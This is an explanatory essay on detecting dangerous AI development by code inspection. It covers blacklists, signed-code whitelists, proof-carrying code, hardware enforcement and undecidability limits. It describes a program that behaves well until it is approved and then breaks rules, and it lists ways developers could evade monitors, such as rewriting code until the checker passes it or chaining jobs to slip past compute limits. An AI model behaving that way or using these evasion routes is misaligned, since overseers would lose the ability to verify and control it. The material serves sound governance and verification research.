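# Detecting dangerous AI development by inspecting code

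## What a monitor would be looking at, and what counts as dangerous

Code inspection is a proposed way to detect dangerous AI development. A monitor, either automated or partly human, would read programs before they run and flag those that would produce dangerous AI. Governments could use it to enforce limits on AI, at home or by treaty, when developers may have reasons to hide what they are doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes code review among 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with a treaty that halts the development of superintelligent AI. In Scher's version, an AI system would screen all the code at high-risk organisations and tell human inspectors only what bears on compliance, such as that a program implements a new training algorithm, without revealing the trade secrets behind it.

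How well code inspection could work depends partly on what the code contains. An AI model such as a chatbot consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Rather than write the weights by hand, engineers write a much shorter program that feeds text through the model and adjusts the weights a little after each batch, so that the model gets better at predicting text. This computation is called a training run, and the program's text, as engineers write it, is the source code. The source code doesn't contain the trained model, which is what most people worry about.

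### The parts of one development job

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes nearly everything about its models, so one of them can serve as an example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 32 billion weights, released with its code, data, logs and intermediate versions. The work took about 56 days, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that it cost $2.75 million, at $2 per chip-hour.

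| Part | In the Olmo 3 job | When a monitor could first inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | One program for the main training, another for the later stages, several more for cleaning data | Before the run, as soon as the authors have written it |
| Libraries | PyTorch and other packages by outside programmers | When the developer installs them |
| Data | About 5.9 trillion tokens (word fragments) of web pages, scientific papers and code, plus smaller sets for later stages | Mostly before the run |
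| Configuration | Model size, learning rate, number of chips and many other settings | In final form, only at launch |
| Starting weights | Random numbers for the first stage, the previous stage's output for each later one | At the start of each stage |
| Chips | Up to 1,024 H100s | At any time, though the chips alone do not reveal the job |
| Finished weights | 32 billion numbers | At the end, with partial versions along the way |

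The 56 days included several runs. The main training took about 9.5 days on 512 chips and another 35 on 1,024, including restarts after crashes. The team then did two parallel runs on selected data and merged the results. Next, it tried four learning rates side by side (the learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step), and later it used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and software scores them. Part of the training data therefore did not exist until training was under way. After releasing the model, the team continued the reinforcement learning for 21 more days on 224 chips and produced a better model. A monitor that approved "the job" on the first day would have had to decide whether the approval covered all of this work.

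The source code also leaves much about a training job unspecified. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, describe a later version of the same training software, which they ran on models ranging from 12.9 billion weights on 16 chips to 1.2 trillion weights on 512. Much of the difference between those jobs is in the configuration. Last-minute overrides can change the settings, and Tao and colleagues point out that the configuration saved after those overrides determines the job, so reading the launch command would not be enough. Some settings have no value until launch. *OpenLanguageModel* (2026) describes a small library for education and research with a tool that checks which chips and how much memory are present, then picks one of several ways to train.

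In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count settings of this kind as part of the "code", along with the model's design and the training algorithm. That makes sense for writing a rule, but the settings are often in a separate file, and a developer can change them soon after somebody has read the program. Developers also change them during training. In one experiment, Tao and colleagues resumed training a model from step 17,000 with one coefficient cut from 0.05 to 0.005 and everything else unchanged.

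Libraries also make a monitor's task harder, because much of the code in a job comes from somewhere else. A developer who follows NVIDIA's instructions for training nanochat, a small open-source chatbot, runs a set-up script that fetches one fixed version of the source code and builds a software package around PyTorch. The job also needs a large download of web text. Fixing the version helps a monitor know which code to read, but reading the set-up script alone would miss most of the job.

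The finished weights come last, and the only known way to get them from the other parts is to do the training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) note in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that even repeated runs don't end in exactly the same weights, because of small variations in the hardware. Predicting what the model will be able to do is a separate problem, and Scher writes that the field lacks a strong basis for it.

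### Three meanings of "dangerous program"

People who discuss code inspection use "dangerous" to mean at least three things, and a monitor that detects one well could be useless for another.

A program can do harm directly when it runs. Ransomware, for example, encrypts every file it can reach so that its owner can demand payment. The monitor has to work out what the program will do to the machines it affects, which is a familiar problem in computer security and isn't specific to AI. Choi and colleagues mention Apple's checking of iPhone apps for malicious code as a model for outside checks on AI developers.

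A program can also be harmless to run and still train a dangerously capable model. The software that Tao and colleagues describe does a lot of arithmetic and saves the result to disk. Any harm comes later, from what the trained model does or what people do with it. So the monitor has to estimate what the finished weights will be capable of before those weights exist. The source code would be nearly the same for the 12.9-billion-weight model as for the one almost a hundred times larger, though the two may well need to be treated differently.

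The remaining meaning of "dangerous" covers an experiment whose result would help someone build more capable models later. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set an AI agent, a model that can write and run code on its own, to improve the training of a small language model. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the training code was 630 lines long, and that in two days the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Each experiment typically ran for five minutes on one chip, according to VentureBeat. Together, the 20 changes cut the training time of a larger model from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%. None of the models involved was anywhere near dangerous, so the monitor would have had to assess the knowledge the experiments produced, judging whether a change was new and whether it would still help at a much larger scale.

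An eleven per cent result on a toy model can matter, because small experiments feed into large models. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) gives an example from Muon, a method for updating weights during training. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, popularised one version of a calculation inside Muon, and DeepSeek-V4, a frontier-scale Chinese model, uses a more accurate version. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett which found that developers had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s for around half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

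Scher calls work that a treaty would forbid "restricted research", and does not settle where its boundary should be. Restricted research may be the hardest of the three to recognise. Many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, and Scher concedes that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict. Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments to find 20 improvements. A monitor reading the same code beforehand would have needed to know which changes would help, which is what the experiments were run to find out.

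### Reading, trying out and watching

Static inspection means judging a program from its text, without running it. Programmers already use automated tools to do this when looking for bugs and security holes, and Scher suggests adapting some of them to look for treaty violations. Because the inspection takes place before the program runs, the monitor can still prevent a violation. It also needs none of the chips that the job itself would use. Its weakness, as the table above shows, is that several of the parts that shape the job's result may be missing or unsettled at the time of inspection.

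A sandbox is a closed environment in which the monitor runs the program and watches its behaviour. This works well for ransomware, which may start encrypting decoy files within seconds, but less well for a training program, because the monitor can hardly run the whole job and has to use a short or shrunken version. To study speed, Tao and colleagues use a version with 2 billion weights instead of the full model's 26.7 billion, keeping the same core path through the code. Running a version like that in a sandbox would show clearly enough that the program trains a language model, and by what method, but would show much less about how capable the full-size model will be. Ettinger and colleagues note that models trained on a small scale often score no better than chance on tests of mathematics and coding. They partly got round this by measuring how much probability a small model gives to the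 right answers, which starts to improve earlier. A sandbox could therefore yield some forecast, though I would not want to base a ban on it.

Live watching means observing the real run on the real chips. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside chips that log activity, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that hardware could support trustworthy reports of a job's computing use, data and training techniques while protecting the developer's secrets. Much of this equipment either does not exist yet or has not been tested against a determined opponent. Scher suggests that cruder signals, such as power draw and memory traffic, could help to tell training from answering users' requests, but expects most realistic definitions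 of restricted research to be harder to enforce this way. A monitor would have time to notice and stop a violation during six weeks of main training, but not during a five-minute experiment.

A monitor can check a training run afterwards if it has a record of the run, which Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls a training transcript. In the version that Choi and colleagues use, the transcript contains the data in order, the settings (including the random seeds) and a series of saved weights. The monitor could repeat the whole run and compare the results, but a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power for its audits as all AI developers combined. Choi and colleagues instead propose tests that repeat only a small fraction of the training.

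### Missed cases and false alarms

Any monitor can make two kinds of mistake. It can pass a dangerous program (a missed case) or flag a harmless one (a false alarm). The false alarm rate is the share of harmless programs it flags.

Reducing one error usually increases the other. Choi and colleagues repeat a stretch of training and compare the resulting weights with those the developer reported, so they have to choose how large a difference to tolerate. If the tolerance is very tight, honest developers fail because of hardware noise, but a loose tolerance lets some forgeries pass.

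Dangerous programs are presumably rare, so even a fairly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a monitor reads a million programs, ten of them dangerous, and catches nine of the ten with a false alarm rate of 1%. It also flags about 10,000 harmless programs, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real, and someone has to review the rest. The same problem arises with any rare target. It is likely to be worst for restricted research, since a forbidden experiment may differ from a permitted one by a few lines of code. Scher warns that badly implemented restrictions could damage permitted research.

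### Where opinions divide

One view is that checking programs before they run is feasible and needed. Another is that no checker can judge every program, because questions about what programs do are in general undecidable, meaning that no procedure answers them correctly in every case. A third is that the danger lies mostly outside the code, above all in how much computing a training run uses. These views differ on four points: whether anyone can read a program's purpose from its source code, how much a faster checking tool would change, whether the code a monitor inspects is the code that runs, and who could be allowed to read it.

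## The case for checking programs before they run

Early proposals for a monitor that stops dangerous AI had it watching the whole world, and reading programs was at most a small part of its work. The idea that such a monitor should read code came later.

### From an AI nanny to a code checker

An early proposal came from the sociologist James Hughes (2007). In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, he urged governments and security firms to build detectors for "self-willed machine intelligence" on top of the networks that already tracked computer viruses. The detectors would look for programs loose on the internet, whether somebody had released them or they had evolved there. Hughes warned that the police would probably need AI of their own and might struggle to control it.

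In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagined a plan centred on a police AI. It would be somewhat smarter than people, have access to surveillance online and in the physical world, and control a large force of robots. It would have a mandate to prevent any technology that threatened its other goals, and would hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technology, that small groups can do more and more damage with it, and that people are losing the ability to keep watch. A journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), presents the Nanny as a way to delay runaway growth in machine intelligence until people understand it better.

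Goertzel's Nanny would inspect nearly everything, and he does not single out source code. When critics asked how it would recognise a smarter rival under development, Goertzel compared it to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. The plan therefore relies on the Nanny's intelligence and not on any particular method of inspection. This leaves it open to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection, summarised in the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, that making such a system safe would mean solving most of the problems of making a safe superintelligence.

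In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought governments could track the leading AI project fairly easily by watching a few well-funded groups. Preventing all unauthorised work would be much harder, because AI research needs only a personal computer and some of the theory needs only pen and paper. An agency could start by looking for capable researchers, who usually leave a trail of papers, conference talks and contacts. But researchers could disguise a secret project as ordinary software development, and then only careful analysis of the code would show its purpose. Bostrom expected this analysis to take so much skilled labour that an agency could do it for only a few suspects.

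In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Alexey Turchin tried to avoid the need for a superhuman guardian. Turchin's "AI Police" would use narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks such as finding patterns in surveillance data, to identify researchers and companies doing forbidden work. It would also put monitoring instruments in every research centre capable of such work. Turchin modelled the plan on predictive policing in New Orleans, where Palantir software picked out potential criminals from their social networks. In a related paper, *First human upload as AI Nanny*, the AI police serve as the operating system for most computers, where they could at least see each program before it starts. Turchin says the plan, which begins with one country taking over the world, is not a recommendation and calls it potentially "both dangerous and immoral".

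Neither Goertzel nor Turchin explains how the monitor would tell a dangerous program from a harmless one. Bostrom comes closest to explaining it, and in his account the obstacle is a shortage of experts to read the code. Scher's treaty design is roughly Bostrom's code analysis without that shortage, because an AI system screens all the code at high-risk organisations.

### Why check beforehand

The main argument for checking a program before it runs is that a later check can only record harm that has already happened. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) compares AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes a forbidden computation from a permitted one. The paper therefore calls for technology that monitors computations in real time and would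 "ideally prevent, rather than simply detect, rule violations".

A trained model is also easy to copy. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, recall that Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, and that its weights leaked within a week and spread through file-sharing networks. An inspector who arrives after such a leak can't recover all the copies. Restricted research is even harder to undo, because the result may be an idea that one person can remember.

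Checking programs after they run can still prevent harm if developers expect to be caught, and much of the work on treaties relies on this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for instance, proposes enforcing limits on training largely by tracking chips and verifying their use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification as a way to give one party more confidence in another, typically by detecting violations. Detection may be enough if other governments have time to respond before the forbidden model is finished, but it would not deter a government that expected the model to protect it from punishment.

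Preventing violations requires more from the equipment than detecting them afterward. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip to check the chip's work against agreed rules. A case that shows signs of tampering is enough if governments only want to verify what a chip has done. For a guarantee about what it will do, the case must also be able to disable the chip permanently before an attacker gets round the rules. False alarms also do more harm, since each one stops somebody's work. Petrie and Aarne therefore make rare false alarms a design requirement, along with low cost. They roughly guess that even a 1–2% cost increase would be a significant burden in typical cases, or 5% where regulation required the device.

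### Searching for forbidden features

The simplest kind of checker works from a blacklist, a list of features that no program may have. The rule-makers might list a particular training algorithm, or code that spreads one training run across more than a certain number of chips. A developer submits the program with its libraries and configuration, and the monitor searches all of it for anything on the list. If the monitor finds a match, it sends the program to a human reviewer, and otherwise it lets the program run.

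Some Nvidia graphics cards provide a partial precedent, because their built-in software could detect when they were being used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that chips could report unauthorised AI training in a similar way, although an evader might modify the built-in software. The cards recognised mining as it happened rather than by reading code in advance, but they do show that a blacklist needs a precise target. Nvidia knew exactly what to look for because Ethereum mining repeated one published calculation.

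AI training has no fixed set of methods for a checker to look for. A blacklist can include known methods but not new ones, and new ones are the most important to catch when enforcing a ban on restricted research. Developers can also rewrite a known method so that it no longer resembles the listed version. If they have a copy of the checker, they can keep rewriting until the program passes.

A blacklist appeals because it leaves most people alone. A weather forecaster or a games studio would run its software as before, apart from the occasional false alarm. The whole burden falls on the monitor, which has to recognise a dangerous program in any form a developer might write it.

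### Running only approved programs

A whitelist reverses the default, so that a program may run only if somebody has approved it. To enforce the list, a chip has to recognise an approved program, and it can do this with a cryptographic hash. This is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second program that matches the hash of the first. The procedure could go like this:

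1. The developer sends a regulator the program, including its libraries and configuration.
2. Reviewers decide whether it complies with the rules.
3. If it does, the regulator calculates its hash and signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the regulator holds.
4. When somebody tries to launch a program, the chip calculates the program's hash and looks for a valid signature on it, using a public key that matches the private one.
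5. Without a valid signature, the chip does not run the program.

Much of this is ordinary technology. O'Gara and colleagues explain that a chip can check that a licence is genuine if it stores the issuer's public key in memory that nobody can modify. Many personal computers already use a feature called Secure Boot to check the signature on their firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine. Petrie and Aarne note that some devices also reject any firmware with a version number below a stored minimum. A regulator could use the same method to withdraw approval from an old program.

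*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires AI chips in the secure areas that hold a model's weights to verify a signature on all code before executing it. The purpose is to stop theft, so a signature means that the developer trusts the code and does not indicate whether the model is dangerous. Because an attacker could combine approved pieces of code into a harmful whole, the standard also suggests checking that operations run in an approved order.

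A regulator would face the same problem. The small routines that multiply matrices are much the same in permitted and forbidden training runs, so approving them separately would achieve little. Approving PyTorch would also achieve little, because it runs whatever training script a developer gives it. The regulator would therefore have to approve the whole job.

But if the hash covers the whole job, including the configuration, changing any setting produces a new program. The Olmo 3 team's four learning rates would have required four approvals, and Karpathy's agent would have needed hundreds. A regulator could approve a range of settings, but somebody would then have to show that every combination within the range was acceptable.

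Chips that require a licence for particular programs are also further off than chips that require a licence to work at all. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a chip that stops working unless it has an unused licence from a regulator, and estimates that existing chips with common security features could support this within a year. That licence need not specify a program. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open research question how to ensure that particular code and weights run only with a licence the chip has verified. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, also still needs research before governments could rely on it.

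Baker and colleagues point out that tamper-proof chips built to block forbidden work would, if they worked, do so even in a data centre that nobody had declared. Inspections of known sites would miss such a data centre, and chips that only keep logs, as in the inspections that Wasil and colleagues describe, help only if inspectors can find them.

A whitelist moves part of the burden to the developer, who has to ask permission and wait. An unfamiliar method no longer gets through just because a monitor failed to recognise it. The chip only has to compare hashes and check a signature, but the reviewers in step 2 still have to understand the program as well as a blacklist monitor would. They have more time and can refuse when they are unsure, but reviewers who refuse often will block a lot of harmless work. This is why a whitelist is more plausible for large AI chips than for every computer.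 Limiting it to those chips, though, would leave out research that needs only a personal computer, the kind that worried Bostrom.

### Making the developer prove compliance

Proof-carrying code is an attempt to shift the work of understanding a program from the computer's owner to the program's author. The computer scientist George Necula developed the idea in the late 1990s as a way to run a stranger's program safely. The owner publishes a rule in a formal language, and the author supplies a mathematical proof that the program obeys it. Before running the program, the computer checks the proof against it. Early applications concerned properties such as type safety, which prevents errors like treating an ordinary number as a memory address.

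Suppose the rule is that a program must never write outside its own block of memory, and the program fills a list of 100 slots, numbered 0 to 99. The proof would show that the counter starts at 0, rises by one each time and stops before it reaches 100, so every write lands in a slot. The checker confirms each step of the proof. If somebody later changes the limit from 100 to 101, the last write would fall outside the list, so the proof no longer holds and the computer won't run the program. The check doesn't depend on what the list is for or on whether the programmer is trustworthy.

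Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python checker for the mathematical system Metamath. People could examine such a small program thoroughly and then rely on it to check proofs from an AI they don't trust. Under their proposal, AI may write the program being verified and its proof, but not the checker.

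The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro propose building this requirement into computer hardware, so that "data center GPUs would not execute AI programs unless they were certified safe" (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing). They would apply similar checks to DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories, so that an attacker would have to get past several of them. They compare the scheme to drug regulation, where a company has to show that its product meets the standard before selling it, except that here the hardware would enforce the standard automatically.

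Proof-carrying code shifts more of the burden onto developers than a whitelist does. If a developer invents a new training method, a blacklist monitor has to recognise it, and a whitelist reviewer has to work out whether it is acceptable. With proof-carrying code, the developer has to work that out and write down the reasons in a form that a small program can check. A harmless program will not run if its author can't find a proof, so developers, rather than the public, bear the consequences of not knowing whether a program is safe.

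Tegmark and Omohundro defend this strictness with an argument from logic. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. The argument is sound for any exactly stated property, but it doesn't guarantee that a safe program has a proof short enough to find. The next section covers this and other limits on certificates.

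### Proving what?

One objection is that nobody has a formal definition of "dangerous AI". A proof checker requires an exact rule, and "this program will not produce a model that could help overthrow a government" is not exact enough. Someone would still have to write that rule, no matter how good proof methods become.

Tegmark and Omohundro anticipate this objection and reply that people could work on many easier but useful requirements before worrying about how to formalise "don't drive humanity extinct". One is that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, which they consider quite easy to state formally. Others concern the security of cryptocurrencies, private messages and critical infrastructure. They would have humans write the requirements, with help from AI.

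The reply is a good case for proving more software correct, and a hostile AI would find it harder to do damage if software had fewer security holes. It is a weaker defence of code inspection, because a proof that a data centre's login system is secure does not help a monitor decide whether the training program running inside should be allowed.

The difficulty is greatest for the trained model. Tegmark and Omohundro think neural networks are generally too messy to verify. They expect powerful deployed systems to be ordinary code instead, which AI would either write directly or extract from what a trained network had learned. If chips ran only programs with a proof of safe behaviour, today's chatbots, which are neural networks, would probably not run on them. Tegmark and Omohundro also acknowledge that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into readable code might already have to be as generally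 capable as a human, and by then the danger the scheme was meant to prevent could have arrived.

A more modest option is to prove something measurable that stands in for danger. Scher and Thiergart do this in their work on treaties. They suggest that the ideal might be to permit development only after international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, but they find this hard to discuss with the present understanding of AI safety. They use a limit on training compute instead. That is something a proof could address. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of data, so a developer would need to prove upper limits on the number of weights, *N*, and the number of tokens, *D*:

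total operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Olmo 3's main training, with 32 billion weights and 5.9 trillion tokens, takes about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. If the limit were 10²⁵ operations, the developer could submit a proof that the program stops after 5.9 trillion tokens and never creates a larger model, and the chips could check the proof before running the program.

Even this rule is easy to get wrong. Nine such jobs, each starting from the weights the last one produced, would together exceed 10²⁵ operations, even though each had a valid proof. To prevent this, the rule would have to count the computing already used to produce the starting weights, and the chips would need a reliable record of it. The rule would also permit almost any restricted research done on a small scale.

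Finding the proofs has become much less of an obstacle. When Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023, the best result they could cite was an AI system from Meta that had proved 82.6% of a collection of Metamath theorems, up from 56.5% for an OpenAI system two years earlier. They conceded that fully automatic verification of code did not yet exist. People had produced a whole verified operating-system core, seL4, but only with what Tegmark and Omohundro called "gargantuan effort". In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that a computer could check. By 2026 AI systems were producing such proofs for research problems too.

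A proof about a program is the same kind of object as a proof about an equation, so it's reasonable to expect AI to make verified software much cheaper. But people had to translate the Olympiad problems into formal language before AlphaProof could start on them. Someone likewise still has to write a formal definition of "won't produce dangerous AI" before chips can be designed to run only programs proven to meet it.

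## The case that no checker can judge every program

Even with an exact definition of "dangerous", a monitor would face a limit that mathematicians found in the 1930s. Some precisely stated questions about programs are undecidable, meaning that no procedure always answers them correctly. Several computer scientists have argued that "will this program do harm?" is one of these questions. The proof is short and valid, but people disagree about how much it matters for monitoring real programs.

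### The halting problem

The best-known undecidable question is whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program and waiting can show that it stops, but not that it never stops. As Evans points out in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017), a program still running after a million steps may stop at step 1,000,001. A checker could also look for repetition, because a machine that returns to exactly the same state must loop forever. But on a machine with unlimited memory, a program that counts upwards forever never returns to an earlier state, so this method misses it.

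Alan Turing proved in 1936 that every other method must fail somewhere too. Suppose that a checker called Halts always finishes and always gives the right answer. A programmer could then write the following program, which runs Halts on its own text:

```
Contrary:
    if Halts(Contrary) answers "yes", loop forever
    otherwise, stop
```

If Halts returns yes, Contrary loops forever, and if Halts returns no, Contrary stops. Halts is wrong either way, so a checker like it can't exist. Anyone who knows what Halts returned can see what Contrary will do, but for every checker, somebody can write a program on which that particular checker fails.

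### From stopping to doing harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used the halting problem to argue that nobody could reliably contain an AI far more capable than people. They imagined a checker, Harm(R, D), that takes any program R with its input D and correctly reports whether running it would harm humans. A second routine, Control, would block the program if Harm answered yes and let it run otherwise. They then described a program with two lines:

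```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run program T on input I
    harm humans
```

The first line of HaltHarm runs another program, T, in isolation so that T itself can't do any harm. The second line does something harmful to humans, and the computer reaches it only if T stops. HaltHarm therefore harms humans exactly when T stops, so a perfect harm checker's verdict on HaltHarm would show whether T stops, without anyone running either program. Such a checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so it cannot exist.

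The isolation in the first line is necessary. Evans, who uses the same argument for viruses, notes that T might infect a file and then run forever. The checker would then correctly report a virus even though T never stops, so its report would not show whether T halts. Evans prevents this by redirecting everything T writes to a temporary copy of the files.

The proof applies to any kind of harm. If the second line were "start a training run above the legal limit", the same reasoning would show that no checker can pick out every program that would start one. The proof also doesn't require a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues introduce that afterwards, by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, so containing it would require judging every program.

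Fred Cohen had used a similar argument against virus detectors three decades earlier. Cohen's *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) describes a virus that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector reports that it is harmless. *Computer Viruses* (1987) concludes that detection is undecidable whether the detector analyses a program before or while it runs. Watching a program run doesn't solve the problem because viruses use the same services as ordinary software. Cohen defines a virus as a program that can modify others to include a possibly evolved copy of itself. By that definition, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) is a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list later undecidability results, including one for detecting behaviour that waits for a trigger.

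A robot's control program is a harder case for this argument because it never needs to stop. It repeatedly reads its sensors and responds, and each response takes a limited time. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, explain that the classical theorems therefore don't apply to it directly. They still conclude that an observer who inspects a robot's program and monitors its behaviour can't always tell whether it will keep to given rules of law or ethics. *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* (2022) gives a simpler version of the proof, in which the robot runs an unrelated computation in the background, a few steps per cycle, and changes its behaviour if that computation ever finishes.

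The 2022 paper also shows that testing the robot interactively would not help if the robot can find out the tester's verdict, because it can follow the rules until it is approved and then break them. This argument applies to any tester, human or automated, because it does not rely on a limit to what computers can calculate. The assumption that the robot learns the verdict is less demanding than it may seem, since under a whitelist a program could infer its approval from the fact that it was running.

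### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general result about properties that depend only on what a program computes, meaning the answer it gives to each input, regardless of how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem covers, for example, whether a password checker accepts only one password.

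Rice's theorem concerns the results that programs return, but a program can do harm without returning a result. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) therefore restates the theorem for the actions a program performs, such as sending commands to a device or writing symbols to a file. The proof generalises HaltHarm by constructing a program that silently runs another computation and, if that computation ends, starts to behave like a program with the property in question.

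The theorem doesn't cover features of a program's text. A checker can always determine whether a program is longer than a thousand lines, loads PyTorch or contains a banned phrase. It can also determine what a program does within a fixed number of steps. The wiki entry *Rice's theorem* gives the example of whether a program stops within five steps, which a checker can determine by running it for five steps. A checker could likewise test whether a program exceeds a limit on training compute by running it and counting the operations, but that would mean doing the training.

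This helps to explain why developers can get around a blacklist. A checker can always decide whether the text of a listed training algorithm appears in a program, but no checker can always decide whether the program behaves the same way as that algorithm. Cohen proved a version of this for an example virus that inserts random statements into each copy of itself. No procedure can always tell whether two such variants are equivalent.

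### Confirming violations and confirming compliance

Even when a question is undecidable in general, a monitor might still be certain about some programs, and Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out which ones. In the paper's setup, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has unlimited time but must support each decision with a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check. Whether one system of certificates can cover every permitted program without mistakes, and whether another can do the same for every forbidden program, depends on the rule for what is forbidden.

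| Rule | What it requires | Certificates for every violation? | Certificates for every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The program never performs a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | What the program publishes is the same whichever of two secrets it was given | No | No |
| Response | Every request eventually gets an answer | No | No |

Under the safety rule, violations are easy to certify. If a program performs the forbidden operation at step 5,000, the number 5,000 is a certificate, because anyone can run the program that far and check. But some safe programs have no certificate. If they all had one, so would every version of HaltHarm in which T runs forever. Somebody could then find out whether T stops by running T while searching for a certificate, since either T would stop or the search would find one. This would solve the halting problem, which is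 impossible.

A monitor can miss even actual violations of confidentiality. It could run the program once with each secret and compare the outputs, but outputs that match so far may differ later. If one run has published more than the other, the slower run may still catch up. The response rule is similarly hard to check, because a program that has answered a million requests may fail to answer the next one, and a request that has gone unanswered for a year may be answered tomorrow.

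Pérez-Acle's example uses Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two prime numbers (8 = 3 + 5, for example). The program goes through these even numbers in order and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not such a sum. It is safe exactly when the conjecture is true, so a certificate that it is safe would be a proof of the conjecture. Mathematicians know of no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but Pérez-Acle still described the conjecture as open in November 2026.

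Pérez-Acle ran the Goldbach program for up to a million steps, and it did nothing forbidden. A similar program, based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, broke the rule at step 1,001. The Goldbach program is only a few lines long, and a beginner could explain every line, but a monitor could understand the code perfectly and still not know whether to allow it.

Any reliable system of certificates will also miss some safe programs. One such program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The system can never certify this program, so the program searches forever and does no harm. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers, each about 940 characters longer than its checker. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) uses a related construction to show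 that people can sometimes judge a program that a checker they trust cannot. If they assume that the checker never errs, they can prove that the program behaves well, while the checker can only answer "don't know".

### How often a checker would fail

When the journal version of Alfonseca and colleagues' argument appeared in 2021, some press reports took it to mean that nobody could design a complex AI without unintended consequences. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem rules out a procedure for arbitrary programs, while engineers care about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers can also make code easier to verify. According to the reply, writing a program whose outcome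 is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

That is a good answer for an engineer who wants to build a safe system. It is less reassuring for a monitor, which has to judge other people's programs, because a developer with something to hide has a reason to make the deliberate effort.

Pérez-Acle's simulations show how large the difference between ordinary and hostile programs can be. They used 2.2 million random programs for a simple imaginary computer, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% broke the safety rule. A test that ran each program for only eight steps missed none of the unsafe programs at the shortest length but 30.2% at the longest. A 64-step test missed two programs overall, and a 128-step test missed none. These counts leave out programs whose true status Pérez-Acle could not establish. The random programs that broke the rule typically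 did so within six steps.

Confidentiality was harder to test. The test wrongly failed between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on the length of the program, no matter how long the test ran. Pérez-Acle traced the errors in the longer tests to programs that publish the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one output is longer than the other whenever the test stops.

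Random programs on an imaginary computer are a poor guide to the software that AI developers write. The simulations do suggest, though, that honest developers would seldom write a program like Contrary by accident. A dishonest one could write it on purpose, and no low average error rate would prevent that. Amer and colleagues make this point with a simple formula, in which the expected loss per program is at least

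α × σ × λ

where α is the chance that a program comes from an adversary, σ is the chance that the adversary gets something forbidden past the checker, and λ is the smallest loss that would follow. Suppose that one program in a thousand comes from an adversary who succeeds half the time. One program in two thousand then defeats the checker, even if it makes no mistakes on the rest.

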